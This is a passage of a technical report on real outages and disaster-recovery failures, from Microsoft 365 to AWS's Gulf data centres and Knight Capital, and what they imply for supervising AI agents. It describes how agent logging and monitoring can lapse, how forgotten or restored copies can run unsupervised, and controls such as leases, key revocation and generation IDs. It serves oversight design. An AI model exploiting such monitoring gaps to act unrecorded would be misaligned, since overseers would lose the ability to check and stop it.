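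According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions together triggered it. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak. In the preliminary report, Microsoft had put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and blamed an unrelated issue from the day before. With 86% of the servers left, each would carry 1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16 times its usual load, before counting the Teams traffic. Microsoft considers such a combination normal, and harmless without the defect.

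An automatic failover had moved the Teams traffic at 01:07 UTC, some 15 hours before the outage. Citing the preliminary report, buckleyPLANET's *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) says that isolated gateway servers failed during those hours and that automation handled the failures. Microsoft's connectivity monitor first detected an increase in problems for users at 16:03, 17 minutes before the official start of the outage. The post's author, Christian Buckley, recommends checking whether anyone is warned when automation keeps repairing the same small fault.

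When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's system sent its traffic to the servers that still worked, which then hit the same defect. Constantin reports that within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If the remaining servers had received all the traffic, each would have faced more than five times its normal share. Barriers between groups of servers were supposed to contain the damage, and Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, counts their failure among the main causes. When engineers restarted servers, the waiting traffic made them fail again.

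Redistributing traffic among servers that are already running does not create new AI instances. The outage is still relevant because Microsoft's list of affected services also included its AI assistant Copilot, its security product Defender, and Purview, which companies use to audit and protect their data. A company that monitored its AI agents through Defender and Purview might therefore have had trouble checking on agents that were still running elsewhere.

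Defender and Purview are not known to have lost any monitoring data. Their place on the list shows that the outage disrupted them, but a disrupted service can still keep its records. Early assurances that no data was lost also deserve caution. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) said on November 16 that readers' email was not lost. In its final report four days later, Microsoft said that some messages had never reached their recipients, according to the Neowin article quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

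As at Cloudflare, the service came back before the backlog cleared. On the afternoon of November 13, US time, Microsoft was reporting sustained recovery but still working through the accumulated email, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft 365 Outage*. According to the timeline in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on November 14, 12 hours after users stopped feeling the effects.

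Some of the emails that customers missed were alarms. *Email stopped for a day* (Heaton, 2026), citing a report in The Register, describes a hotel in Brühl, Germany, where a faulty dosing system put too much chlorine into the pool on November 13. The hotel's monitoring system detected the problem and emailed staff a warning, but the email never arrived. Paramedics checked more than 15 people, and five went to hospital. An alert about an AI agent can fail in the same way if it depends on a single email service, even when the agent and the software monitoring it are working properly.

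### When monitoring causes the outage

OpenAI's outage of December 11, 2024, is the main case against designing a service so that it cannot run without its monitoring, though the other cases might suggest that design. A new telemetry service, part of an effort to see the state of OpenAI's systems more clearly, overloaded the company's control planes.

The damage grew quickly with the size of a cluster. OpenAI explains that every machine in a cluster sent requests to the control plane, and that each request took more work to answer in a larger cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of machines, the total load is proportional to the square of that number, so a cluster of 2,000 machines would put 100 times as much load on its control plane as a cluster of 200. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster without trouble. Before the rollout, its engineers had checked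 how much processor time and memory the service used, but not how much load it put on the control plane.

The machines that run OpenAI's models could largely work without the control plane, but they needed it to look up one another's network addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses, so services continued after the control planes failed, until the copies expired over the next 20 minutes. By the time the services began to fail visibly, the rollout had reached many more clusters.

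Engineers had to reduce the load on the control planes before they could remove the telemetry service. They simultaneously shrank clusters, blocked network access to the administrative interface and added control-plane servers. OpenAI then planned to end its products' dependence on the control plane.

In Cloudflare's 2023 failure, some services went down only because they depended on log-processing programs in a building without power. This gives engineers another good reason to couple a service loosely to its monitoring. However, an AI agent built this way can go on working for hours after the monitoring has failed.

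### Failing open or failing closed

A service fails open if it keeps running when one of its safeguards is down, and fails closed if it stops. Cloudflare's network failed open in 2023, when it kept carrying traffic even though most customers could not get the raw logs for it. Stopping the traffic to protect customers' records would have taken their websites offline. Operators face the same choice with other safeguards, such as the content filters that screen an AI system's answers.

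Failing closed adds the safeguard's faults to those of the service. Suppose an AI agent works 99.9% of the time and its logging system 99.5%, and the two fail independently. In a 30-day month of 720 hours:

- An agent that fails open is down for 720 × 0.001 ≈ 0.7 hours. It also works without logs for 720 × 0.999 × 0.005 ≈ 3.6 hours.
- An agent that fails closed never works without logs, but it is down for 720 × (1 − 0.999 × 0.995) ≈ 4.3 hours.

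The operator has to decide whether 3.6 hours of unlogged work are worse than 3.6 hours of extra downtime. If the agent drafts replies that a person reads before sending, the missing logs may matter little. An agent that pays out money can do harm that is hard to undo, while a customer can usually wait another hour for a refund. In a hospital or a power grid, stopping for an hour might be dangerous.

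Anyone who can disable an agent's logging can let it work without a record if it fails open, or stop the service if it fails closed. An operator can limit both risks by letting the agent read documents and answer questions while its logging is down, but not make payments or delete anything.

Another compromise is to fail open for a limited time. Suppose the company's refund agent pays four customers a minute, and its connection to the log collector fails from 14:00 to 15:00. At 14:10 the agent misreads a new rule and begins approving claims it should refuse. A monitoring program would normally detect this in the logs within about a minute and stop the agent. The table assumes that every refund after 14:10 is wrong.

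| When logging fails | Refunds delayed by the fault | Wrong refunds before 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues | None | 50 minutes × 4 = 200 |
| The agent stops at once | 60 minutes × 4 = 240 | None |
| The agent continues for 15 minutes, then stops | 45 minutes × 4 = 180 | 5 minutes × 4 = 20 |

With the 15-minute limit, a brief network fault does not interrupt the work, and the agent can issue at most 60 unsupervised refunds during a long one. Each successful log delivery restarts the 15 minutes. The agent's own server or the payment service must enforce the limit, because the monitoring program cannot send a stop command based on logs it has not received.

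### What buffered logs can restore

A buffer keeps logs until the collector is working again. If the refund agent stored an hour of logs on its own server, the company could later read why it approved each claim. Without the buffer, the payment service's records would still list the payments but not the agent's reasons. The buffer would not have prevented any of the 200 wrong refunds, because the agent was unsupervised from 14:00 to 15:00, when nobody was receiving its logs.

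Buffers also run out of space. If the agent writes 2 megabytes of logs a minute, a 1-gigabyte buffer lasts 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. Storing the logs from an outage as long as Cloudflare's, which lasted 2,441 minutes, would take almost 5 gigabytes. When the buffer is full, the agent has to overwrite old logs, discard new ones or stop work. Some queues also drop entries after a time limit, which is how GitHub lost about 200,000 notifications in 2018.

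After the fault, the collector has to process the stored logs as well as the new ones. If it can work at 1.25 times the normal rate, an hour of stored logs takes four hours to clear, because only a quarter of the normal rate is left for the backlog. If it processes the oldest logs first, it will still be 45 minutes behind at 16:00, and the monitoring program will be checking what the agent did at 15:15. If it processes new logs first, the monitoring program can detect current misbehaviour at once and check the missing hour later. A company whose agent failed open should therefore process the newest logs first, or keep the agent stopped until the collector has caught up.

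Logs buffered only on the agent's own server may be lost if engineers rebuild it after the outage, as Cloudflare did with its servers in Oregon. Engineers can copy the logs elsewhere first, but customers then wait longer for the service to return.

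## Data centres lost in Daejeon and the Gulf

GitHub, Cloudflare, Microsoft and OpenAI had their services running again within days. Two other disasters destroyed equipment and took much longer to recover from. In September 2025 a fire burned out part of a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon, and in March 2026 Iranian drones began striking Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Korean recovery took three months, and Amazon's was unfinished after six. The staff in Daejeon lost access to the record of what they had to restore. In the Gulf, Amazon told customers to rebuild their systems in other regions while some of the original systems were still running. Any implications of these disasters for AI agents are inferences.

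### The fire in Daejeon

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs data centres for South Korea's ministries and agencies. In its Daejeon building, lithium-ion backup batteries were in the same rooms as the servers. NIRS had recognised the danger and was moving the batteries to a separate room in the basement. On the evening of September 26, 2025, one of them sparked during the move and started a fire on the fifth floor.

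The fire began at about 20:15 and burned out one server room, according to the timeline in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), the reform plan that South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) drew up afterwards. Staff cut that room's power at 23:02 and shut down all the systems in the building between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning. The fire directly damaged 96 systems. The government switched off the other 551 to protect them from heat, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*. Asia Business Daily's *87 Administrative Systems Restored* reports that the government skipped the standard shutdown steps, which made restarting slower.

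Engineers began restoring systems on the evening of September 28. By November 14 they had 693 working again in Daejeon. The last 16, which they moved to the NIRS centre in Daegu, were ready on December 30, 95 days after the fire.

### A list compiled from memory

The early figures add up to 647 systems (96 + 551) and the later ones to 709 (693 + 16). The government published a list of 647 on September 30 and revised the total on October 9. NIRS normally tracked its systems in an internal management program called nTOPS, which was unavailable after the fire. According to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Visits Daejeon NIRS on the 10th*, the list was based on surviving documents and staff recollections until engineers restored nTOPS. The interior minister, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*, said that with nTOPS back the government could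 confirm the total accurately.

Asia Business Daily attributes the 62 additional systems on the revised list to the division of some systems by function, which turned one entry into several. It gives no breakdown, so staff may have originally missed many of the 62 or none. The revision also lowered the apparent recovery rate. The 193 systems the government had restored by October 9 were 27.2% of the 709 on the new list, but would have been 29.8% of the old one.

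An operator of AI agents must also choose what to count. If a refund agent passes work to three helper agents, an inventory may list one system or four. A list written from memory can therefore disagree with the restored inventory even when nobody has lost track of any agent.

Real omissions from the list would be more dangerous with AI agents than they were in Daejeon. Every system in the building was off, so one missing from the list stayed off, and its users had a reason to complain. Nobody would complain about an extra copy of an agent running in another city. Staff are also more likely to remember the services people use every day than a standby, a test copy or an agent overdue for retirement, so a list compiled from memory is least reliable for the instances most likely to be unsupervised.

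Divided responsibility can make such a list harder to compile. NIRS ran the machines in Daejeon, each ministry ran its own software on them, and the AI strategy committee found that nobody managed the risks across both. An official from one of the agencies housed there told the committee that NIRS shared too little information about the state of its systems. Each ministry presumably knew its own services, but compiling the full list would have meant asking all of them. A company would have the same difficulty if one team ran its servers and many other teams ran agents on them.

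A current copy of the inventory in another building would probably have solved the problem in Daejeon, since the set of systems was unlikely to have changed much on the night of the fire. Such a copy becomes less accurate once recovery starts, because engineers create new instances on new machines, as they did in Daegu. They therefore need an inventory they can update during the disaster from a site that still works. The committee's plan does not mention nTOPS by name, though it may be among the systems due for better protection.

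### Data without a backup

The largest loss was G-Drive, an online store for officials' working files. It was in the room that burned, and NIRS had no backup. The fire destroyed about 858 terabytes, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*, which puts the number of users at 125,000. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), published the day before, gives about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive. The government expected final reports to survive, because officials also file documents for approval in a separate system called Onnara.

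At the end of October, the director of NIRS said that no other significant data was missing, although data from the day of the fire was hard to recover, according to Asia Business Daily's *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored*. NIRS said it backed up most major systems once a day, so losing up to a day's data was to be expected.

A ministry official said G-Drive had no backup because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". An AI agent's detailed logs are often suited to the same kind of storage. They are bulky and rarely read, so an operator has good reason to keep them on the cheapest disks available. If the operator keeps no backup of them, as NIRS kept none of G-Drive, a fire will destroy the record of how the agent did its work, even though the finished work survives in the business systems.

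### More standbys

Only 28 of the 647 systems in Daejeon had standby servers at another site to fail over to, Asia Business Daily reports, and none of the 96 in the burned room did. Another 19 had replicated data but no servers ready to use it. In March 2024 one agency had asked NIRS for disaster recovery for a system in the most important class. NIRS refused a month later, saying it had not yet settled its policy for that class.

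The AI strategy committee proposes equipping 8,207 more government systems by 2030. The table shows how the proposed arrangement varies with a system's importance.

| Class of system | Example | Target recovery time | Copy at the second site | Systems to equip, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, core national | Resident registration | Up to 1 hour | Running at all times | 109 |
| A2, essential to the public | Disease-control information | 3 to 12 hours | At least 20% of the system on standby | 307 |
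| A3, important administration | Budget accounts | 1 to 5 days | Replicated data only | 418 |
| A4, general | Agency home pages | None given | Stored backups | 7,373 |

Only 416 of the 8,207 systems would have servers running or standing by at a second site. Cost is a likely reason. For 2026 the government budgeted 212 billion won for 13 systems that run at two sites at once, or 16.3 billion won each. It budgeted 94 billion won for 121 systems with replicated data only, or about 0.8 billion won each. Running at two sites was therefore budgeted at about 21 times as much per system.

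More standbys would make another 95-day recovery less likely, but there would also be more copies to track in the inventory. A system in the top class has two copies running from the start, and in three of the 13 cases planned for 2026, the second copy would be in a private company's cloud. If those systems were AI agents, the government would need the company's cooperation to be sure that both copies had stopped.

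The plan also requires agencies with disaster recovery to rehearse it realistically at least once a year. The committee's model is Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which cuts power to its headquarters without warning. During such a rehearsal, an operator could also switch off the inventory and ask staff to list every running copy of every agent. Any omissions would show which copies nobody remembers.

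### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres kept separate so that one fault should not disable every zone. The UAE region has three. At about 12:30 UTC on March 1, 2026, "objects" struck a data centre in the zone called mec1-az2 and caused "sparks and fire", according to the AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an archive of AWS's notices, shows that less than two hours later AWS was describing a localised power problem and recommending the region's other zones.

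By the next morning a second UAE zone, mec1-az3, also lacked reliable power, and customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, according to TahawulTech's *AWS says recovery ‘many hours away’ after power disruption hits ME-CENTRAL-1*. A zone in Bahrain had also lost power. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE sites and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Three weeks later, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), from the networking company Alkira, reported problems in a second Bahrain zone. The last reported strike came in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026). Fires, shock waves and water from the fire-suppression systems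 added to the damage.

AWS's advice changed as the damage spread. On March 2 it told customers in Bahrain who needed to recover immediately to restore from snapshots or start replacements, either in an undamaged zone or in another region (IsDown, *Increased connectivity issues and API error rates*, 2026). The same day, Red Hat, a software company that runs a service for its customers on AWS, recommended other regions, "ideally in Europe" (Red Hat, *AWS Outage*, 2026). By March 24 AWS was strongly advising everyone with workloads in the Middle East to move them elsewhere.

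A customer who moved an agent the shortest distance each time could have left copies behind at several sites. Suppose a company ran an agent in mec1-az2 on March 1. It started a replacement in mec1-az3 that afternoon, another in the undamaged part of Bahrain on March 2, and a fourth copy in Frankfurt after Bahrain failed again. The Frankfurt copy would be the authorised one, and its three predecessors would be in damaged buildings. No customer is known to have done this, but each move would have followed the advice in force at the time.

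Careem, a Dubai-based company, completed its migration overnight, according to daily.dev's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers*, a summary of an Ars Technica article.

On April 21 Pingoru's tracker marked the UAE incident "resolved". Nine days later AWS said repairs would take several months, and its status page listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Software set to return work to the UAE as soon as the tracker marked the incident resolved would have sent that work to a damaged region.

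As of mid-September, the latest known status, AWS could not restore customers' data in Bahrain or the resources and data held only in the UAE zone mec1-az2 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was effectively offline, and Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) also describes sites in both countries as still out of service. AWS was still trying to recover resources in the other two UAE zones, according to the notice reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. It was also replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update on restoring its services "in the coming months".

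### Originals left behind

In its spring notice, quoted by Tom's Hardware, AWS said the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, but that "some workloads continue to function normally". It strongly recommended that customers migrate everything they could still reach and restore the rest from remote backups. A customer who followed this advice while their server was still working would build a second copy while the first one ran.

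A careful engineer starts the replacement and checks that it works before stopping the original, so the two overlap. The overlap lasts longer if the replacement is hard to set up, and AI services may be especially hard to move because they need scarce hardware. Justin Copie, head of the cloud consultancy Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce the capacity for running AI models is. A company that could not find enough capacity in Europe would have reason to keep its agent in the UAE for as long as the agent still worked.

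Stopping the original may also be difficult. TahawulTech reports that on March 2, existing servers in mec1-az1 were expected to keep working while errors affected the region's EC2 API. Customers rent servers through EC2, and their software uses its API to start and stop them. According to Red Hat, the AWS console, the website for doing the same by hand, was working again by the morning of March 3. A disaster can therefore spare a server but damage the controls its owner would use to switch it off. A faulty API may still carry out some commands, so these reports don't prove that anyone failed to stop a particular server.

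The database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that workloads in Bahrain were not operational and that nobody could modify, migrate or back them up. An agent stopped there would do no harm while it was off, but its owner could not delete it or set it to stay off when the power came back.

The table sets out the possibilities. The last column is inference.

| Condition of the original | Where | What the owner could do | If nobody stops or removes it |
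|---|---|---|---|
| Still running | Parts of the UAE region in spring 2026 | Copy it elsewhere, then stop it if the controls work | Two copies work at once |
| Off, possibly recoverable | Bahrain in March; some resources in two UAE zones | Restore a backup elsewhere | The original may start again after repairs |
| Unrecoverable, according to AWS | Data in Bahrain, as of September; resources held only in mec1-az2 | Restore a backup elsewhere, if one exists | It will probably never run, but the inventory may still list it |

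AWS's September announcement does not prove that an old agent is gone. In the UAE it covered only what was held "exclusively" in mec1-az2, and an agent whose server was in that zone may have kept its memory in a database with copies in the other two zones. AWS also said that it could not restore access, which is weaker than saying that the disks had been destroyed. An owner who needs proof of deletion would have to ask AWS what happened to the hardware.

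### Bills as a way of noticing forgotten machines

Cloud companies charge for the time each server runs, so a forgotten server normally appears on the customer's bill. The bill is useful for supervision because the cloud company compiles it without relying on the customer's own inventory, and it survives if that inventory burns. An operator that runs its own servers, as the Korean government did in Daejeon, usually has no outside supplier that sends it such a list.

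Bills are most useful for finding leftover instances in a region that should be empty. Once a company has moved out of the UAE, any charge for that region means that something is still there. But AWS waived all charges for the UAE region for March and then suspended billing while repairs continued, so a customer's UAE bill was zero whether it had shut everything down or left servers running. The waived charges had reached an estimated $150 million two months after the first strikes, according to daily.dev.

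AWS also told customers that "you will not see any March 2026 usage" for the region in their cost reports, according to an email quoted by longform.social. These reports record which services a customer used, and companies consult them in security investigations as well as in budgeting. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, considered the waiver reasonable after the strikes but objected to the removal of the usage data. A customer who suspected in May that an old agent had been running in March could no longer check the ordinary usage reports. Other evidence may survive, such as AWS's internal records or the logs of outside services that the agent contacted. The email covered only March, so it does not show that AWS removed data for later months.

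The waiver also removed a financial reason to shut down the old copy. A company that runs an original and its replacement normally pays for both, but the UAE copy was free. This made it easier to run both copies safely during the move, but also to forget the old one afterwards.

Companies would miss some AI agents even with normal billing. Suppose a company spends $60,000 a month on cloud services and leaves one machine running for all 720 hours of a 30-day month.

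- A small server that runs the agent's program and sends its questions to a model elsewhere costs $0.20 an hour: 720 × 0.20 = $144, or 0.24% of the bill.
- A large server that runs the model itself costs $30 an hour: 720 × 30 = $21,600, or 36% of the bill.

Anyone who reads the bill would notice the large server but could easily miss the small one, which can issue just as many refunds. The small server's use of the model would be a better clue, because the model's supplier charges for it separately. If the old agent and its replacement do similar amounts of work, the supplier's bill roughly doubles, even if AWS has suspended its own charges for the damaged region. This check doesn't work if the customer rents the model from AWS in the same region.

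### When a damaged region comes back

GitHub had to reconcile two copies of its data after a break of 43 seconds, and the break in the UAE may last a year. Suppose the refund company had an agent running in mec1-az3 when the zone lost power on March 2, with 200 refunds waiting. The company restored a backup in Frankfurt and paid those customers the same week. Months later, AWS repairs the old server's connections and turns it on. The server's settings start the agent automatically, and it resumes processing the 200 refunds that the company has already paid.

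By then the agent could fail all three tests of supervision. Somebody may have replaced its inventory entry with the Frankfurt agent's during the move. It may be sending its logs to a collector that the company closed in April. If the company now stops its agents through a control program in Frankfurt, that program may have no record of the old agent. After a short outage, the engineers who made the switch are still around when the original agent returns, but after several months they may have changed jobs.

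The company would discover the agent too late if it relied on billing. At four refunds a minute, the agent needs 50 minutes to pay all 200 customers a second time, while a monthly bill may not arrive for weeks. The company could check the region's charges daily instead, but that would work only once AWS starts charging again, and AWS may well restore some servers before then.

The company can prevent the duplicate payments while the region is still unreachable. In March it can give the Frankfurt agent new keys and ask the payment service to cancel the old ones. This requires no contact with the UAE, and the cancellation remains in force however long the repairs take. When the old agent starts, the payment service rejects its requests. The company has to do the same for every outside service the agent can use, including email and customer records, so it needs a list of the agent's keys. If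 that list was stored only in the UAE, the company has to work from memory, like the staff in Daejeon.

A lease would also stop the agent from resuming if it had to get permission from a service outside the region before starting work. Its permission from March would have expired, and the lease service could refuse to renew it. The company could then examine the old agent, copy anything from its memory that the Frankfurt backup had missed, and delete the agent.

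The company can take both precautions and still not know that the old agent exists. To keep track, it needs an inventory entry for each original it left behind, with the zone where the agent ran, its last known state and the name of someone responsible for removing it. The entry should stay open until that person confirms that the original is gone, even if AWS takes another year to reopen the region.

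## Old versions that return: Knight Capital and restored snapshots

An old agent can return when engineers repair the server it ran on. Old software can also return on a server that never failed, if somebody misses an update or reverses one. Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, did both, and lost more than $460 million after its order system went wrong on August 1, 2012. A deployment error caused the failure, and an emergency rollback (a return to a program's previous version) made it worse. The failure didn't involve AI or disaster recovery.

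### The eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, received customers' orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled each one. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled its case against the firm, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop the child orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the customer's order was filled.

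In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. It intended the code to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. On July 27 Knight began installing the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

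On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

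### The rollback

Knight had no procedure for handling such an incident, so its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Going back to the previous version is a natural response when trouble starts just after an update. But incoming orders still carried the flag intended for the August version, and with the July software restored, the flag started Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

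A complete inventory of the eight servers would still have missed the fault, because the problem was the version that one of them was running. An operator of AI agents therefore also needs to record each instance's version and check it on the machine itself. Some controls work even when that record is wrong. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. A company could likewise compare the refunds its agent pays with the claims customers have made, and stop the agent when the two diverge.

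According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first brought under a rule on brokers' access to markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

The order also describes an earlier, smaller loss that did involve disaster recovery. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend recovery test with test data. On Monday morning one trading desk mistakenly kept using that data to generate price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but it had no general way to detect when a system was relying on stale data. Recovery rehearsals can leave test material in use, so an operator who rehearses with copies of AI agents needs to confirm afterwards that the copies are gone.

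### What a snapshot brings back

The rollback at Knight affected one program, but restoring a snapshot can roll back a whole machine. A snapshot is a saved state of a running system from which an operator can start it again. Operators often take snapshots of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a physical one under a control program called a hypervisor.

*When Virtual is Harder than Real* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2005) warned that restoring a virtual machine to an earlier state can undo security work. It can bring back patched flaws, disabled accounts and passwords, retired encryption keys and removed viruses. Maintenance tools assume that a machine's history runs in a straight line, but a virtual machine's history can branch because an operator can start several copies from any saved point.

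A rollback also doesn't erase what outsiders have learned since the snapshot. Some systems use one-time passwords, which are safe to send openly because each works only once. If an eavesdropper records one and the operator then restores a snapshot from before it was used, the machine has no record of accepting that password, and the eavesdropper can use it again.

A rollback may erase the machine's own logs too, according to STIG Viewer's *Virtual machine rollbacks are performed when virtual machine is connected* (2016), which reproduces a security rule for VMware servers. The rule requires administrators to disconnect a machine from the network or power it off before rolling it back. Keeping a restored AI agent offline would also give the operator time to update it before it could act.

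Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed storing security settings where a rollback does not revert them. The table applies that idea to the refund agent after it is restored from a month-old snapshot. The outcomes it lists are inferences.

| Change since the snapshot | If only the agent's machine holds the change | If an outside service holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The company lowers the agent's limit from $500 to $100 | The agent can pay $500 again | The payment service refuses anything over $100 |
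| A supervisor forbids payments to one customer | The agent has no record of the instruction | The agent loads the instruction when it starts |
| Engineers add a filter for forged receipts | The agent runs without the filter | The filter still checks every claim |
| The company revokes a stolen key to the agent's machine | The machine accepts the key again | The login service rejects the key |

### USN rollback

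In Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and passwords, a restored copy can go wrong without producing an error. Several servers, called domain controllers, each hold a copy of the directory and send one another their changes. Each controller numbers its own changes in increasing order, using update sequence numbers (USNs). The controllers that receive these changes record the highest number received from the sender, along with an "invocation ID" that identifies the sender's current database.

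Microsoft's *A Windows Server domain controller logs Directory Services event 2095* gives an example with three domain controllers. An administrator copies DC1's disk after DC1 has made ten changes. DC1 makes 40 more changes, which reach DC2 and DC3, and then fails. The administrator restores the old disk image using a method Microsoft does not support.

| DC1's change numbers | Change | On DC1 after the restore | On DC2 and DC3 |
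|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Ten user accounts created | Present, with the old passwords | Present, with the new passwords |
| 11–20 | Passwords reset for those ten accounts | Missing | Present |
| 21–50 | Ten users, ten computers and ten security groups created | Missing | Present |
| 11–50, used a second time | The first 40 changes after the restore | Present | Never arrive |
| 51 onwards | Later changes | Present | Arrive normally |

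DC2 does not send the missing changes back, because its records show that they came from DC1. DC1 then reuses the numbers 11 to 50 for new changes, and its partners skip these because they have already received changes with those numbers. Microsoft's replication tools report no errors. From number 51 on, new changes spread normally again, but DC1 and its partners still differ on the earlier ones.

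Some users cannot log in through DC1 because it has their old passwords or no record of their accounts. The example also implies that if the administrator had reset a stolen password, DC1 would accept the stolen one again, which would be harder to notice than a failed login.

Newer versions of Windows Server detect some of these rollbacks. When a controller sends a number that a partner has already acknowledged, and its invocation ID has not changed, Windows logs event 2095 and pauses the controller's logon service so that users cannot change their passwords there. Windows detects the rollback only if the partner receives an old number. If DC1 made 41 changes before its next contact with DC2, its number would already have reached 51, and the rollback could go unnoticed.

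A supported restore avoids the problem by giving the database a new invocation ID. The other controllers then treat DC1's new changes as coming from a new source, and DC1 can receive the changes it missed.

An AI agent that numbers its payments could fail in a similar way. Suppose the payment service ignores any number it has already received from the same agent, to avoid paying twice. The agent has made 50 payments when the company restores it from a snapshot taken after the tenth. If the restored agent moves on to new customers, it reuses numbers 11 to 50, and the service ignores those 40 payments as repeats. A new identifier for the restored agent would solve this and let investigators distinguish its payments from those of the earlier copy. But the service could then no longer recognise a repeat of a payment the earlier copy had made, so the company would first have to update the agent's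 record of whom it had paid.

### An identifier that changes after a restore

Since 2012 hypervisors have been able to signal a rollback to the software inside a virtual machine through VM-GenerationID, a random 128-bit number that the software can read. According to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the current specification, the number changes when an operator restores a snapshot or backup, clones the machine or fails over to a disaster recovery site. It stays the same after a pause, a reboot or a live migration, in which the hypervisor moves a running machine without interrupting its history. Broadcom's *VM-Generation ID support in vSphere* confirms that VMware's hypervisor supports the feature, as Microsoft's does.

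Active Directory keeps a copy of the number in its database. After a snapshot restore and at every reboot, a controller compares that copy with the hypervisor's current number, according to Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)*. If they differ, the controller takes a new invocation ID and discards its pool of identifiers reserved for new accounts, so that it doesn't issue the same ones twice. Other controllers can then send it the changes it missed. Any changes it had not yet sent to another controller are permanently lost, according to Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Deployment and Configuration*.

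The hypervisor changes the number only for operations it carries out itself. If an administrator copies an old disk file over the current one, or restores the file with ordinary backup software, the number stays the same. A failover between storage systems can have the same effect if the second system is not fully up to date, according to *Cases where VM-GenerationID doesn’t help make Active Directory virtualization-safe, Part 1* (2013). The virtual machine then starts from older data with an unchanged number. Even backup software built for virtual machines can leave the number unchanged after a restore. Dell's *NVP-vProxy* lists this as a known limitation of its NetWorker software.

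A changed number also has no effect unless a program checks it. Microsoft's *Virtual machine generation identifier* tells developers to store the number and compare it again before any time-sensitive operation, such as committing data to a database. The number can be out of date by the time the program receives it, much as a lease can expire just after a program checks it. Developers can avoid missing a change by having Windows notify the program.

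Linux was slower to offer this to ordinary programs. *#snapsafe*, a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference session, described a kernel that used the identifier only to refresh its own random number generator, so other supposedly unique identifiers stayed identical in every clone. In January 2026, Itazuri submitted a counter (*ptp*) that rises when a hypervisor loads a snapshot but not during live migration, with optional notifications to programs. Kernel developers accepted it (*Merge branch 'ptp-vmclock-add-vm-generation-counter-and-acpi-notification'*).

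A changed identifier indicates that the machine is a restored or cloned copy, but not how old its data is or whether the original is still running. An AI agent could stop and request a new lease when the identifier changes, but the lease service would still need its own record of which copy should be active.

### Checkpoints of AI agents

Developers of AI agents save checkpoints so that a long task can resume after a fault. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups 12 checkpoint systems by what they restore. The table gives one example of each kind.

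| What the checkpoint covers | Example | What a restore brings back | What it does not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent framework | LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Files and running programs |
| The workspace | Cline | Project files, task history or both, as the user chooses | Running programs and files outside the workspace |
| The whole machine | E2B | Files, memory and running programs | Anything outside the machine |

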